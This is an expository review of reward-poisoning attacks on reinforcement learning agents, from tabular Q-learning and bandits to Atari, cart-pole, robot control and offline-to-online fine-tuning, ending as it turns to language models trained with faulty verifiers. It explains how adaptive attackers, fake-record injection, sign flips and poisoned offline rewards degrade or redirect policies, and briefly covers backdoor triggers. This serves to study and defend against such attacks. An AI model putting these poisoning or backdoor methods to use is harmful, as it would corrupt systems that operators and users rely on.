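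They then compared two attacks by counting the steps, out of 100,000, on which the agent had not adopted the target policy. A fixed attack, which always makes the same change for the same state and action, averaged 9,430 such steps over 1,000 runs. An adaptive attack, which chooses each change based on the agent's current Q-values, averaged 30.4. The comparison is not quite fair, because the fixed attack could change each reward by up to 0.2 and the adaptive one by up to 1. When both were limited to 0.1, the adaptive attack did no better than the fixed one. Both still worked at that limit even though it is below Δ₃, which is 0.132, because exceeding Δ₃ guarantees success but is not required for it.

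Most of the fixed attack's steps pass before the agent reaches the wall. The agent starts next to the goal and gets to the wall only through several random moves to the left. If it otherwise always goes right and its exploration rate is 0.1, this takes about 8,000 steps on average, according to the equations in the paper's appendix. An adaptive attacker avoids this wait by first making left moves look attractive, which draws the agent to the wall. It then teaches the agent the bad habit there and restores the normal behaviour elsewhere.

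These agents were new learners, with Q-values starting at 0 and a constant learning rate of 0.9 rather than the theorem's shrinking rates. At that learning rate, each reward replaces nine-tenths of the old estimate, so earlier training would hardly have slowed the attack once the agent was at the wall. Trained agents often explore less, however, and with an exploration rate of 0.02 the same equations give an average wait of about a million steps before the agent reaches the wall. Training can thus protect rarely visited states from a fixed attack because the agent keeps away from them, but it offers much less protection against an attacker who can steer the agent there.

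### A trained pole-balancer

Zhang and colleagues also attacked a policy that was already good. They trained a deep Q-network on cart-pole, a simulated task in which the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent earns 1 per step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the track, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. The trained agent balanced the pole for all 200. Training continued during the attack, but Zhang and colleagues froze every layer of the network except the last so that the attacker had fewer parameters to track.

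A simple attacker subtracted 1.1 from every reward, which turned each +1 into −0.1. The other attacker was itself a reinforcement learning agent, trained to make the victim's test score as low as possible. Both degraded the policy, but the learned attacker did so much faster. Zhang and colleagues plot the results as curves and do not quantify the difference. They compare the attacks only with each other, not with continued training on clean rewards or an attack from the start of training. The test therefore shows that a more skilled attacker can degrade a trained policy faster, but not whether training had made the agent harder to damage.

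The constant penalty of −1.1 works because it changes the reward for each step from 1 to −0.1, so the best policy is to let the pole fall quickly. Adding −0.9 instead would have left each step worth 0.1, and the best policy would still have been to balance for as long as possible.

A false reward of −0.1 at every step is a slow way to teach the agent to let the pole fall, because it lowers the value of "left" and "right" equally. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, so that balancing indefinitely is worth 100 under true rewards and −10 under false ones. If every estimate were updated fully once per round, the value of balancing after k rounds would be −10 + 110 × 0.99ᵏ. It would take about 240 rounds to drop below −0.1, the value of letting the pole fall at once. An attacker who can treat the two actions differently does not have to lower the value that far. In most positions the agent can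 recover from one wrong move, so "left" and "right" differ little in value, and the attacker only needs to reverse which is higher in enough positions.

On Atari, by contrast, random and fixed delays did about as much damage as a learned attack. Several differences between the experiments could explain this:

- Mistimed rewards in Pong disturb the comparison between actions directly. Even a crude delay hides which action earned a point, which leaves a cleverer attacker little to add.
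- The cart-pole attacker could alter the rewards' values and not just their timing.
- Zhang and colleagues trained their attacker on the victim's actual test score, whereas the Atari attacker had only its substitute objective.
- A network that trains only its last layer is a linear learner, and Schaul and colleagues found that preferred actions change far less often in linear learners. A crude attack on cart-pole therefore got less help from accidental reversals.

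No experiment has separated these explanations. The first seems the most important because it explains both why the simple attack is weak on cart-pole and why the simple attacks are strong on Atari.

### Some tasks resist cheap attacks

When Q-values are stored in a table, an attacker can change the reward for one action without affecting the others. Larger tasks need learners that share parameters between actions, which can make the attack harder. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study linear decision processes, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state and action, and the probability of each next state is linear in the same features.

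Suppose a car can brake with strength 0, 0.5 or 1, and its reward is a linear function of the strength. The reward for 0.5 is always halfway between the other two. An attacker who changes the weights can make 0 or 1 look best, but can't make 0.5 look better than both.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this idea into a test of which target policies an attacker can impose with total corruption that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The test searches for false weights that leave the rewards of the target actions unchanged and make each target action better than its alternatives by the widest possible margin. If that margin is positive, the attacker can impose the target this way on any learner whose average performance approaches the best available, because the attacker corrupts rewards only when the learner departs from the target, which happens less and less often. If no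 positive margin exists, at least one standard algorithm resists every attack whose total corruption grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

For an ordinary table with each reward change capped at Δ, the margin is 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ), where Δ₃ is the feasibility threshold of Zhang and colleagues. The margin is positive exactly when Δ is above Δ₃, so the new test includes their result as a special case.

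The researchers tried the test on three simulated control tasks: a two-legged runner, a car that has to climb a hill and a pendulum. In each, the attacker wanted a specific wrong behaviour, such as running backwards. The researchers trained a network to describe each task in approximately linear terms, then collected 100 descriptions that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust. Within 20,000 episodes, the attacker achieved its goal in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable cases and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones. The same task could fall into either class depending on the description the network learned, so a "robust" result for one description may not hold for the original task.

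The margin depends on the task, the features and the target policy, but not on what the learner knew when the attack began, so prior training does not change the long-run result. The same is true of the bounds of Zhang and colleagues. Robustness here means only that imposing one chosen policy requires a lot of reward corruption. An attacker who just wants the agent to do badly can choose among many bad policies, some of which may require much less.

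### How clean data raises the price of an attack

The clearest results on the value of earlier clean data come from bandit problems, which have only one state, like the task with actions A and B. Researchers call the actions arms. A popular algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds an uncertainty bonus to each arm's average reward and picks the arm with the highest total. An arm's bonus shrinks as the algorithm tries it more often.

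An attacker can mislead a new bandit learner with little total change to its rewards. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Li and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker can make UCB choose a target arm in nearly all of T rounds while the total change grows only with the logarithm of T. When the learner picks another arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average below the target's. The learner then seldom returns to that arm, so the attacker seldom has to intervene. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) reports that the number of corrupted rewards can also stay logarithmic. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduces the total change to the order of √(log T) and proves that no attack can do much better.

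These attacks start at or near the first round. Jun and colleagues did not test a later start, but their formulas suggest that it would require much more corruption. To suppress an arm, the attacker must remove a total reward roughly equal to the number of times the learner has tried that arm, multiplied by the arm's advantage over the target. If a learner has tried its best arm 10,000 times and the advantage is 1, the attacker has to remove about 10,000 points before the target looks better. A well-trained learner has picked its best arm in almost every round, so this total grows in proportion to the length of clean training rather than to its logarithm.

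Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, derive a similar rule for an attacker who cannot alter real rewards but can add fake records, such as false reviews. To suppress an arm, the attacker needs more than this many:

(U − L)/(L − r_min) × (N + B)

N is the number of clean records for the arm, and B is the maximum number of times the learner might still try it after the attack. U is a high estimate of the arm's true reward, L is a low estimate of the target's, and r_min is the lowest reward the system accepts. In the two-action task, U = 1, L = 0 and r_min = −1. If the learner never tries A again, B is 0 and the rule gives N, as plain averaging does.

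In one experiment, UCB chose among ten films with real viewer ratings, and the attacker tried to make it choose the least popular one. The attacker waited until the learner had tried a rival film about 350 times, then added all the fake ratings for that film at once. Attacking earlier would have left the rival with a large uncertainty bonus, which would have brought the learner back to it. Over a million rounds, the learner chose the target film 99.68% of the time. When the attacker added the same number of fake ratings at random times, the share fell to 0.02%. This was probably because most of the fakes arrived after the learner had collected far more clean ratings for the best films, too many for the fakes to outweigh. Scattering the fakes may also have made them less effective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a late start.

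More clean data does not always favour the defender. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that begins with a log of past data, to which the attacker can add fake records only before deployment. In the paper's tests, each film started with five clean ratings. The attack made UCB choose the target film, *Glitter*, in every round after deployment, although only 11 of the film's 669 ratings had been four stars or more. For ten films and a million rounds, the paper's formula for the attack's size gives roughly 120,000 fake ratings. About two-thirds of these are high ratings for the target, because genuine ratings gradually dilute their effect.

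The proofs assume that the clean log is small. With a larger log, each film's average rating is harder to shift, so the attacker needs more fake ratings. But the learner is also less uncertain about the rival films and less likely to try them again, which reduces the number of fake ratings needed to keep it from choosing them. Which effect is larger is an open question.

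## Does it matter when the attack starts and how often it strikes?

In *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, Majadas, García and Fernández (2021) varied when the attack began and how often it struck in a simulated maze. In some runs they let the agent learn from correct rewards for 1,000 episodes before the attack, which very few other experiments on reward poisoning have done.

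### A late attack in a maze

The maze is a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles and several goals, each 20 to 25 steps from the start. Reaching a goal earns 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on the goal, and all other steps earn 0. The episode ends after 500 steps if the agent has not reached a goal. Each move has a 10% chance of going in a wrong direction. The researchers generated 50 random grids and averaged the results over them, with ten runs for each setting.

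The agents learned with SARSA, a variant of Q-learning that updates each Q-value using the action the agent takes next, even if it is random, rather than the one with the highest Q-value. The learning rate was 0.125 and the discount factor was 0.95. Some agents were ε-greedy, meaning they explored with a set probability ε. The others chose actions with the softmax function, whose temperature controls how random the choice is.

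The attacker knows nothing about the learner and sees only the rewards. Whenever the agent reaches a goal, the attacker flips the sign of the reward with probability p.

With correct rewards, every agent reached a goal within 1,000 episodes, although agents with an exploration rate or temperature above 0.7 behaved almost at random. The attack began at episode 1,000 with p = 0.3. Every ε-greedy agent, including the one that never explored, fell to its worst performance within a few episodes. Those with low exploration rates partly recovered while the attack continued. The softmax agents dropped just as sharply and did not recover. When p was above 0.4, all the learned policies failed, and only agents that explored heavily still occasionally reached a goal by luck.

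Majadas and colleagues also show how each agent learns without an attacker, a baseline that the Atari study lacks. Their curves show the speed of the collapse less precisely, because each point averages 100 episodes. The collapse was clearly fast, but it is hard to tell whether it took 5 episodes or 50.

The collapse at p = 0.3 occurs even though 70% of the goal rewards were still correct, because a constant learning rate gives recent rewards a lot of weight. The average reward for reaching the best goal falls from 1 to 0.4, which is still better than the 0 for going anywhere else. But if the Q-value of the last step has settled near 0.4, three false rewards in a row push it below zero, and such a run occurs about once in every 50 arrivals. The agent then chooses almost any other move over entering the goal, so it stops collecting the rewards that would correct the mistake unless it enters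 the goal by accident.

### What exploration does

Majadas and colleagues argue that agents with low exploration rates are resilient because they reach a goal often, which brings them more true rewards than false ones. But the proportion of true rewards is the same for every agent, so the advantage must come from the number of visits. An agent that reaches the goal in most episodes soon collects enough true rewards to outweigh an unlucky run of false ones.

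SARSA probably adds to this advantage, because its Q-values account for the agent's own random moves. A goal reward of 1 is worth about 0.36 from 20 steps away, but only about 0.05 if random detours stretch the route to 60 steps. An agent that explores a lot therefore has smaller Q-values at the start of the maze, and smaller gaps between them for false rewards to overcome.

The two kinds of agent probably differ because an ε-greedy agent needs only the order of its Q-values to be right, while a softmax agent also depends on their size. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 0.9 and 0.5 and the temperature is 0.1. The softmax agent picks the better action 98% of the time. If false rewards shrink both Q-values by 60%, their order stays the same, but the agent picks the better action only 83% of the time. Mistakes at that rate add up quickly over a 20-step route.

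A low exploration rate creates a different obstacle for an attacker who wants particular behaviour. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how many steps their adaptive attack needs to teach an agent wrong actions in k chosen states. Part of the limit grows with (A/ε)ᵏ, where A is the number of actions and ε is the exploration rate. To reach the next chosen state, the agent may have to pass through states where the attacker has already taught it to turn the wrong way, and it gets past each one only by happening to explore in the right direction. With two actions and three chosen states, the factor is 8,000 at an exploration rate of 0.1 and a million at 0.02. This is a worst case, but it suggests that a trained agent that explores little may be slow to learn wrong actions in several states.

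### Why flipping every reward takes the fewest flips

An attacker who wants to avoid attention might be expected to strike rarely. Majadas and colleagues found that this costs more false rewards in total. At p = 0.3, the attacker needed more than 1,000 flips to destroy the policies of the agents that explored most. At p = 0.7, fewer than 400 were enough, and flipping every goal reward took only about half as many as that, or roughly 200 at most. (Their conclusion gives a looser figure for flipping every reward, fewer than 400.)

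The drop from 1,000 to 400 exaggerates the effect because the two figures describe different agents. At p = 0.7, the researchers excluded agents with exploration rates above 0.6, reasoning that they reached goals mostly by luck. The comparison between p = 0.7 and p = 1 does not have this problem and shows an effect in the same direction.

This is because every true reward undoes some of the damage. If the last step has a Q-value of 1 and the attacker flips every reward, the value drops below zero after six flips. At p = 0.7 this takes about ten arrivals on average, seven of them with a false reward. Flipping every reward therefore saves only about one false reward the first time the policy breaks, but at p = 0.7 the policy does not stay broken. If the value has sunk to −0.1, one true reward of 1 lifts it to about 0.04, and the agent starts returning to the goal. The attacker then has to break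 the policy again. At p = 1 no true reward arrives to start this recovery.

Ruining a whole policy in this maze would take more than six flips, which helps explain why the totals reach the hundreds. The agent can enter a goal from up to four sides, each with its own Q-value, and the maze has other goals. Exploration also keeps bringing the agent back to goals by accident, and each visit adds a flip to the count even if the policy is already useless.

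The attack that needs the fewest flips is not the hardest to notice. True rewards in this maze are never negative, so an operator who checked the range of the rewards would catch the first flip at any value of p. In a task where rewards are sometimes negative, an unbroken run of penalties would stand out far more than an occasional one. Majadas and colleagues measure the effort of an attack by its number of flips and do not test any detector.

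### The same attack from the first episode

In a second set of runs, the exploration rate of the ε-greedy agents fell steadily from 1 at the start to 0 at episode 5,000. Majadas and colleagues attacked these agents from the first episode, with values of p from 0 to 1. When p was below 0.3, the agents eventually needed only a few more steps to reach a goal than they did with correct rewards. At 0.3 and 0.4, the policy got worse once exploration had dropped a lot. At 0.5 and above, the agents failed throughout.

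Majadas and colleagues conclude that declining exploration makes an agent more robust. It is tempting to conclude as well that an early attack is weaker than a late one, since the late attack at p = 0.3 caused a collapse. But those late attacks hit agents with fixed exploration, so two things changed at once. The four possible combinations show what is missing:

| | Fixed exploration | Declining exploration |
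|---|---|---|
| Attack from the first episode | No results | Little harm below p = 0.3, worse at 0.3 and 0.4, failure from 0.5 |
| Attack after episode 1,000 | Collapse at p = 0.3 with partial recovery for some agents, failure above 0.4 | Plotted, but not discussed in the text |

The right-hand column should give the fairest comparison because the agents share an exploration schedule. Majadas and colleagues plot the two cases side by side, but they describe only the early attack and don't quantify the difference.

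Even a clear gap between the two plots would be weak evidence about trained policies. At episode 1,000 the exploration rate is still 0.8, so the agent takes a random action four times out of five. The researchers themselves say that agents exploring this much behave almost at random. These agents' Q-values may already favor the right actions, but the agents do not yet perform well. If both runs stop at episode 5,000, the late attack also has 1,000 fewer episodes to do harm.

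Heavy exploration also hides damage from an early attack. An agent that acts mostly at random scores badly whatever its Q-values are, so the score cannot fall much until exploration declines. This could partly explain why attacks at p = 0.3 and 0.4 seemed to take effect late. Regular test episodes with exploration switched off would have separated what the agent had learned from the effect of its random actions.

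The late attack on agents with fixed exploration and the early attack on agents with declining exploration caused complete failure at about the same value of p, at or just under one half. At p = 0.5 the average reward for reaching a goal is zero, so a learner has no lasting reason to go there, however well it was trained beforehand. This fits the result of Zhang and colleagues that a learner's starting Q-values do not affect the bounds it ends up within. A test of whether training protects a policy would need to compare new and trained agents at values of p below one half, with the same fixed exploration rate and the same number of attacked episodes, and include a run with correct rewards for each.

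### Two attacks on new learners with opposite results

Experiments on new learners have produced conflicting results about how much harm a small share of false rewards can do. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (Han, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that defends an emulated network of 32 nodes, three of which an intruder already controls. The agent can isolate and patch a node, reconnect one, move the critical server or do nothing. With correct rewards, a double deep Q-network learned to protect the server and keep 21 nodes safe.

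In each batch of experience that the agent draws for training, the attacker flips the rewards that would most increase the agent's loss, a measure of how far its Q-values are from their update targets. Han and colleagues capped the flips at 5% of all the agent's experience and at between one and five per training update. Behzadan and Munir's survey describes the 5% as a limit on each training step. The loss rose, but the agent still learned the best actions. Han and colleagues note that the attack can delay learning significantly but do not say how long the delay was.

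In their introduction, they describe turning to the attacks once they had a working agent. But an attack can delay an agent in learning the best actions only if the agent does not know them yet, so the result seems to be about a new learner. They also limited some attacks to the first three steps of each episode, though these falsified the state of the network and not the rewards. These attacks did less harm than attacks on every step, but still worked.

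Xu and colleagues found far more damage from fewer false rewards. One of their tasks was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop forwards over 600,000 training steps. The attacker could change the reward on 6,000 (1%) of those steps. The table shows the agent's best score during training, averaged over ten runs, for two standard algorithms, TD3 and SAC.

| Attack on 1% of steps | TD3 | SAC |
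|---|---|---|
| None | 3,502 | 3,496 |
| Fixed change at random steps | 3,482 | 3,355 |
| Sign flips | 3,157 | 3,521 |
| Penalty for actions close to those of a random policy | 159 | 2,220 |
| Penalty for actions far from those of a random policy | 963 | 2,224 |

The damage grew abruptly as the attacker corrupted a larger share of steps. When the attacker penalised actions close to the random policy's, TD3 scored 2,845 with 0.5% of steps corrupted but only 159 with 1%. SAC's score fell from 2,220 at 1% to 55 at 2%. SAC's scores at 1% varied widely between runs, which suggests that the attack ruined some runs and largely failed in others.

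The successful attacks work because they consistently penalize the same actions. The attacker picks a random policy in advance and subtracts 25 points whenever the robot's action is close to what that policy would do. The robot learns to avoid those actions, and after that the attacker rarely needs to change any more rewards. If hopping requires some of those actions, even the best policy that avoids them is poor. The same changes scattered over random steps average only a quarter of a point per step and affect good and bad actions alike.

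Han and colleagues' attacker flips whichever reward most increases the loss, which may be for a different action each time. If 5% of the rewards for an action have the wrong sign, its average reward is still 90% of the true average, so the best action usually still looks best. A flip also changes a reward by only twice its size. A good Hopper agent earns about 3.5 points a step, so a flip changes its reward by about 7 points, much less than a penalty of 25.

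The sign-flip row in the table supports this explanation, because it comes from the same task with the same number of corrupted steps. But the attacks also differ in timing. The sign-flipping attacker strikes at every opportunity until the budget runs out, probably within the first few per cent of training, and the agent then has the rest of the run to learn from correct rewards. The weak result may therefore be partly because the attack ended early. The two studies also define success differently. Han and colleagues ask whether the agent eventually finds the best actions, whereas Xu and colleagues would count a long enough delay as a successful attack.

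Waiting until the agent is trained could help or hinder an attacker of the kind that Xu and colleagues describe. A trained agent takes its good actions all the time, so penalising them would use up the attacker's budget quickly until the agent changed its behaviour. But the attacker can also learn from a trained agent which actions are good. Xu and colleagues found that the attack usually worked better when it penalised the actions of an expert policy instead of a random one. In a swimming task run under another study's limits on the attacker, the average reward over training fell from 30 without an attack to 15 when the attacker used a random policy, and to −2 when it used an expert one. Someone attacking a new learner would need to get an expert policy from elsewhere, while someone attacking a trained agent could copy its behaviour, though Xu and colleagues did not test this.

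### Attacks that wait for good performance

In the wireless-network study, *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, the attacker flips or shrinks rewards only while the agent's estimated Q-value is above a threshold. With a higher threshold, there were fewer attacks and the agent performed better, averaged over ten random seeds. This is not quite a test of starting later, because the attack can stop and restart as the agent gets worse and recovers.

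At a high threshold, shrinking the rewards did more harm than flipping them. The study's explanation is that smaller rewards steadily keep the agent from reinforcing good actions. Another possible reason is that flipped rewards quickly push the estimate below the threshold, which stops the attack, while shrunken rewards lower it slowly and let the attack last longer.

Late starts are better documented for attacks on what the agent sees than for attacks on rewards. Behzadan and Munir's survey summarises their experiment on Pong and Breakout, in which they began altering a deep Q-network's observations when it was at or near its best performance. The agent got worse but recovered fully during the attack when they altered each observation with a probability of 0.2 or 0.4, and did not recover at 0.8 or 1. The survey also describes an experiment by Kos and Song, who attacked an agent using a different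 algorithm in Pong after it had reached its best level. Altering observations only when the agent expected a reward soon was far more effective than altering them at regular intervals. Neither result carries over directly to rewards, because a false observation can cause a bad move at once, before the agent has learned anything from it.

No other study, including those published from 2024 to 2026, appears to vary when a reward attack starts while keeping everything else the same. There is also little research on the best moments to strike during training. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) studies backdoors, hidden behaviours that an agent shows only when it sees a certain trigger. The researchers trained a second agent to choose when to insert the trigger during the victim's training. The victim performed the hidden behaviour more than 80% of the time during training, but much less often in later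 tests. The second agent had learned to pick moments when the victim was likely to take that action anyway, so the victim never learned to respond to the trigger.

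## Would a trained policy get worse even with correct rewards?

A trained policy often gets worse, at least for a while, when training resumes, and its score can fall sharply even if every reward is correct. The Atari study has no comparison run that continues training with correct rewards, so the whole fall would be attributed to an attack that began when training resumed.

### How far good policies fall

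Most of the evidence comes from agents that train first offline, on recordings of earlier actions and rewards, and then online, on the results of their own actions. The task and its rewards stay the same throughout.

In *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (2025), Wang, White and White trained policies offline for three simulated robots, then continued training them with SAC, one of the two algorithms that Xu and colleagues attacked. They averaged 15 runs per setting. For two of the robots, every policy's performance dropped nearly to that of random actions before it recovered. For the third, better policies dropped further. Wang and colleagues also tested methods meant to prevent the drop, such as keeping a copy of the old policy or penalising departures from it. When they started from a near-optimal policy, each method still lost performance in at least one of two tasks.

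For *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned agents in 63 combinations of task, recordings and pretraining method, with 10 seeds each. In 32 of these, the pretrained policy clearly outperformed the behaviour in its recordings. These policies began fine-tuning with an average score of about 0.62, where 1 is roughly expert performance.

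| What the agent learns from online | Worst drop in the first 50,000 steps | Best gain over the starting score in 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| New experience only | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| New experience, after 5,000 steps of acting without learning | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| New experience and old recordings | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| New experience and old recordings, with a penalty on unfamiliar actions | 0.07 | 0.27 |

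When trained only on new experience, the policies lost more than half their score on average, but later rose well above their starting level. The standard deviation of the drop was about as large as the average drop, so some policies probably lost very little of their score while others lost nearly all of it.

Both studies measure the drop at the worst moment, which exaggerates it. A policy whose test scores vary between 80 and 100 will eventually score 80, even if it has not changed. The result also depends on the length of the run. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that one common fine-tuning method, IQL, made policies worse in almost all cases, but it also describes an early drop that became an improvement by the end of a million steps.

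### Why correct rewards can do damage

One cause is continuing to train without the old data. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) removed the offline data when their agents began learning online. On a simulated kitchen task, agents using two standard offline algorithms fell to a success rate of nearly 0% and never recovered. Agents using a third algorithm, designed for later fine-tuning, also got worse but recovered. The networks' value estimates stayed accurate on new experience but became less accurate on the offline data, and these errors grew more when the agents kept less of that data.

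Wrong value estimates for unfamiliar situations make this worse. Many offline algorithms deliberately give low values to actions missing from the recordings. When the agent reaches unfamiliar states online, it uses these low values in its update targets, so it also lowers the values of the actions that led there, including good ones. Zhou and colleagues call this a "downward spiral".

Estimates that are too high do damage in a different way, which Wang and colleagues illustrate with a small example, given here with invented numbers. A trained agent correctly values action A at 1 and action B at 0.2. B leads to a state that is really worth nothing, but the agent has never seen it, and the network values it at 10. The learning rate is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent tries B by chance and receives a correct reward of 0. The update target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so B's value becomes 0.9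 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.08, and the agent now prefers it. The agent then picks B another 33 times before enough correct rewards bring its value below 1. A single correct reward was enough to reverse the preference here, while the two-action task described earlier took seven false rewards at the same learning rate.

Accurate value estimates for the old policy would not fully remove the problem. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) argues that these estimates describe how well the old policy does, while fine-tuning needs the values of the better policy the agent is moving towards.

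Zhou and colleagues' remedy is a warm-up in which the trained policy acts for 5,000 steps without learning, so that the store holds some relevant experience before the first update. With this procedure, a real robot arm improved from inserting a peg in 13 of 20 attempts after pretraining to succeeding in all 20 after 18 minutes. But Li and colleagues found that the same warm-up reduced the average worst drop only from 0.35 to 0.33. The two findings are compatible because Zhou and colleagues' agents also got worse at first, so the warm-up seems to do more to help an agent recover than to prevent the drop.

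Agents can also forget how to handle situations they have stopped visiting. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) pretrained a robot arm on the last two of four jobs, then trained it to do all four in sequence. It could not practise the last two while it was learning the first two, and after 100,000 steps its success rate on the final job had fallen to 0. This is not strictly a continuation of the same training, because the robot's task had changed. Their test on NetHack, a dungeon game with many levels, comes closer. The pretrained policy had learned by imitating a much stronger program and scored about 5,000 points, but it rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse, and it did not recover. Fine-tuning with an added penalty for departing from the pretrained policy raised the score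 to more than 10,000.

The last cause, which takes longer to appear, is that networks can lose plasticity, the ability to adapt to new data. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) catalogues more than 50 ways to counter this. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known test with 100 seeds in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated four-legged robot learns to walk while the friction of the ground changes every 2 million steps. The robot's performance collapses after about 4 million steps when it is trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm.

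Grieco and colleagues attribute the collapse to shrinking exploration. The agent draws each movement from a bell curve around its preferred value, and the curve narrows during training. Halving the curve's width roughly doubles the gradient and quadruples the curvature of the training objective, so a learning rate that was safe becomes too large. Reducing the learning rate accordingly prevented the collapse, but the robot's score then levelled off slightly above 2,000 points, while other methods reached about 4,000.

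Policies can also collapse when the task does not change. In *Manifold Percolation* (2025), a PPO agent controlling a simulated running robot did well until about epoch 180, then declined sharply under the same reward function. *Feasibility-Aware Energy Management of a Hydrogen-Enabled Community Microgrid* (2026) reports a run that reached its best score, −8,938, in episode 95 but ended at −22,079 after 300 episodes. We cannot tell from that single run how common such collapses are. By contrast, the agent in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (2026) kept improving for a trillion steps because it gathered far more experience between updates.

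These causes probably matter less for the Atari study. The steepest drops occur when an agent switches from learning from recordings to learning from its own experience, whereas the Atari networks presumably learned by playing the same games. But if they resumed training with an empty store of past experience, some of the collapse might have happened even with correct rewards.

### Poisoned recordings that do harm later

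An attacker can enlarge the drop in performance when a policy moves from offline to online learning. Yu, Kang and Zhang (2024), in *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL*, poison the rewards in the offline data so that the pretrained policy performs well in tests but gets worse once online learning begins. The attacker does not interfere with online learning, so every reward in that stage is correct.

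Suppose that, with correct rewards, offline training would give a familiar, good action its true value of 8 and an unfamiliar, bad action a value of 3. Poisoned rewards raise both estimates by 6, to 14 and 9. The agent still prefers the good action, so testing the policy reveals nothing wrong. Once the agent is online, correct rewards bring its estimate for the good action back down to 8. The agent has not tried the bad action, so that estimate is still 9, and the correction causes the agent to switch to the bad action.

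An attacker has to raise the values indirectly, through false rewards. In the version of *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning* submitted for review, the attacker trains a stand-in agent on the same recordings, so needs no access to the real one. The attacker then repeatedly adjusts the false rewards to raise the stand-in's estimates for randomly chosen actions. An extra term in the attacker's objective helps preserve the pretrained policy's performance.

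Yu and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks, with five seeds each. In Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a grid with holes, the attack lowered the average score from 0.65 to 0.3 during online learning. When the attacker instead added the same amount to every reward, the score stayed above 0.45. In Hopper, a one-legged robot task, altering 2% of the recorded rewards lowered the score from 3,000 to 2,600. These changes were large, averaging up to 4 points on rewards that range from 0 to 6.

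In Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, the score fell from 3,800 to 2,500. Agents with clean recordings scored between 3,200 and 4,000 during online learning, so the attack lowered the score by between 700 and 1,500 points, depending on the clean agents' score at the time. All the victims should recover eventually, since their new rewards are correct.

This attack falls between the two types, because the false rewards arrive while the agent is still learning its first policy, as in an attack from scratch, but the damage appears only after the policy has become good. It also makes continued training on correct rewards an unreliable control. An operator who suspects tampering and tries this will see the drop anyway, and may attribute it to the usual difficulties of moving to online training. For the control to be valid, the policy's earlier rewards must also have been correct. Later work,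 such as *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), considers corrupted data in both the offline and online stages.

### Four runs that would isolate the attack

To find out whether a trained policy is easier or harder to damage than a new learner, researchers need to run each with clean rewards and with poisoned rewards, for four runs in total. These invented scores, from 0 to 100, illustrate possible results.

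| Run | Start | After 50,000 steps | After 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New learner, clean rewards | 0 | 40 | 90 |
| New learner, poisoned rewards | 0 | 15 | 40 |
| Trained policy, clean rewards | 90 | 70 | 95 |
| Trained policy, poisoned rewards | 90 | 50 | 55 |

After 50,000 steps, the poisoned policy has fallen 40 points from its starting score. It would have lost 20 points even with correct rewards, so the attack accounts for only the other 20. The attack has done more damage to the new learner, which is 25 points behind its clean counterpart, although measuring the trained policy against its starting score makes that policy look more vulnerable. By 500,000 steps, the clean policy has recovered and risen 5 points above its starting score, while the poisoned policy is still 35 points below it. The attack's effect is therefore 40 points, which the fall from the starting score now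 understates.

Subtracting the clean decline can also mislead if researchers do it at only one point in training. For two of Wang and colleagues' robots, the clean run fell nearly to the level of random actions. An attack could hardly have lowered the score further at that point, so its measured effect would have been close to zero, even if it later prevented the recovery. Researchers therefore need to test the four runs at several points in training.

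All four runs should use the same learning rate, exploration rate and number of steps. Both attacks should also have the same budget, set as a fixed number and size of reward changes rather than a percentage of rewards. In a maze that rewards only reaching a goal, a trained agent reaches goals much more often than a new one, so flipping 30% of the goal rewards would corrupt many more of them for the trained agent. The researchers should also decide in advance whether the trained agent keeps its stored experience, and treat its clean and poisoned runs alike.

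The number of seeds matters because the comparison combines the random variation of four runs. Suppose scores vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 15 points. With five seeds per run, the standard error of the difference between the two attack effects is 2 × 15/√5, or about 13 points, which is far too large to detect the 5-point difference in the example after 50,000 steps. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points, half the difference, would take 144 seeds per run.

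## Do language models lose ability when their rewards are wrong?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and by the end of that stage it can usually solve some mathematics problems and write some working code. Many then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model answers questions, a verifier returns a reward of 1 for each answer it accepts and 0 for each it rejects, and a learning algorithm updates the model. The verifier can be a simple program or another language model. Its mistakes affect a policy that is already trained, so RLVR provides far more evidence about such policies than games and mazes do.

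This evidence doesn't quite match a late attack on an Atari agent. The models were capable in general but rarely near their best at the task, and correct rewards often raised their scores by 20 points or more. False rewards could therefore do a lot of harm just by preventing this improvement. None of the studies below first trains a model to its best with correct rewards and then switches to false ones.

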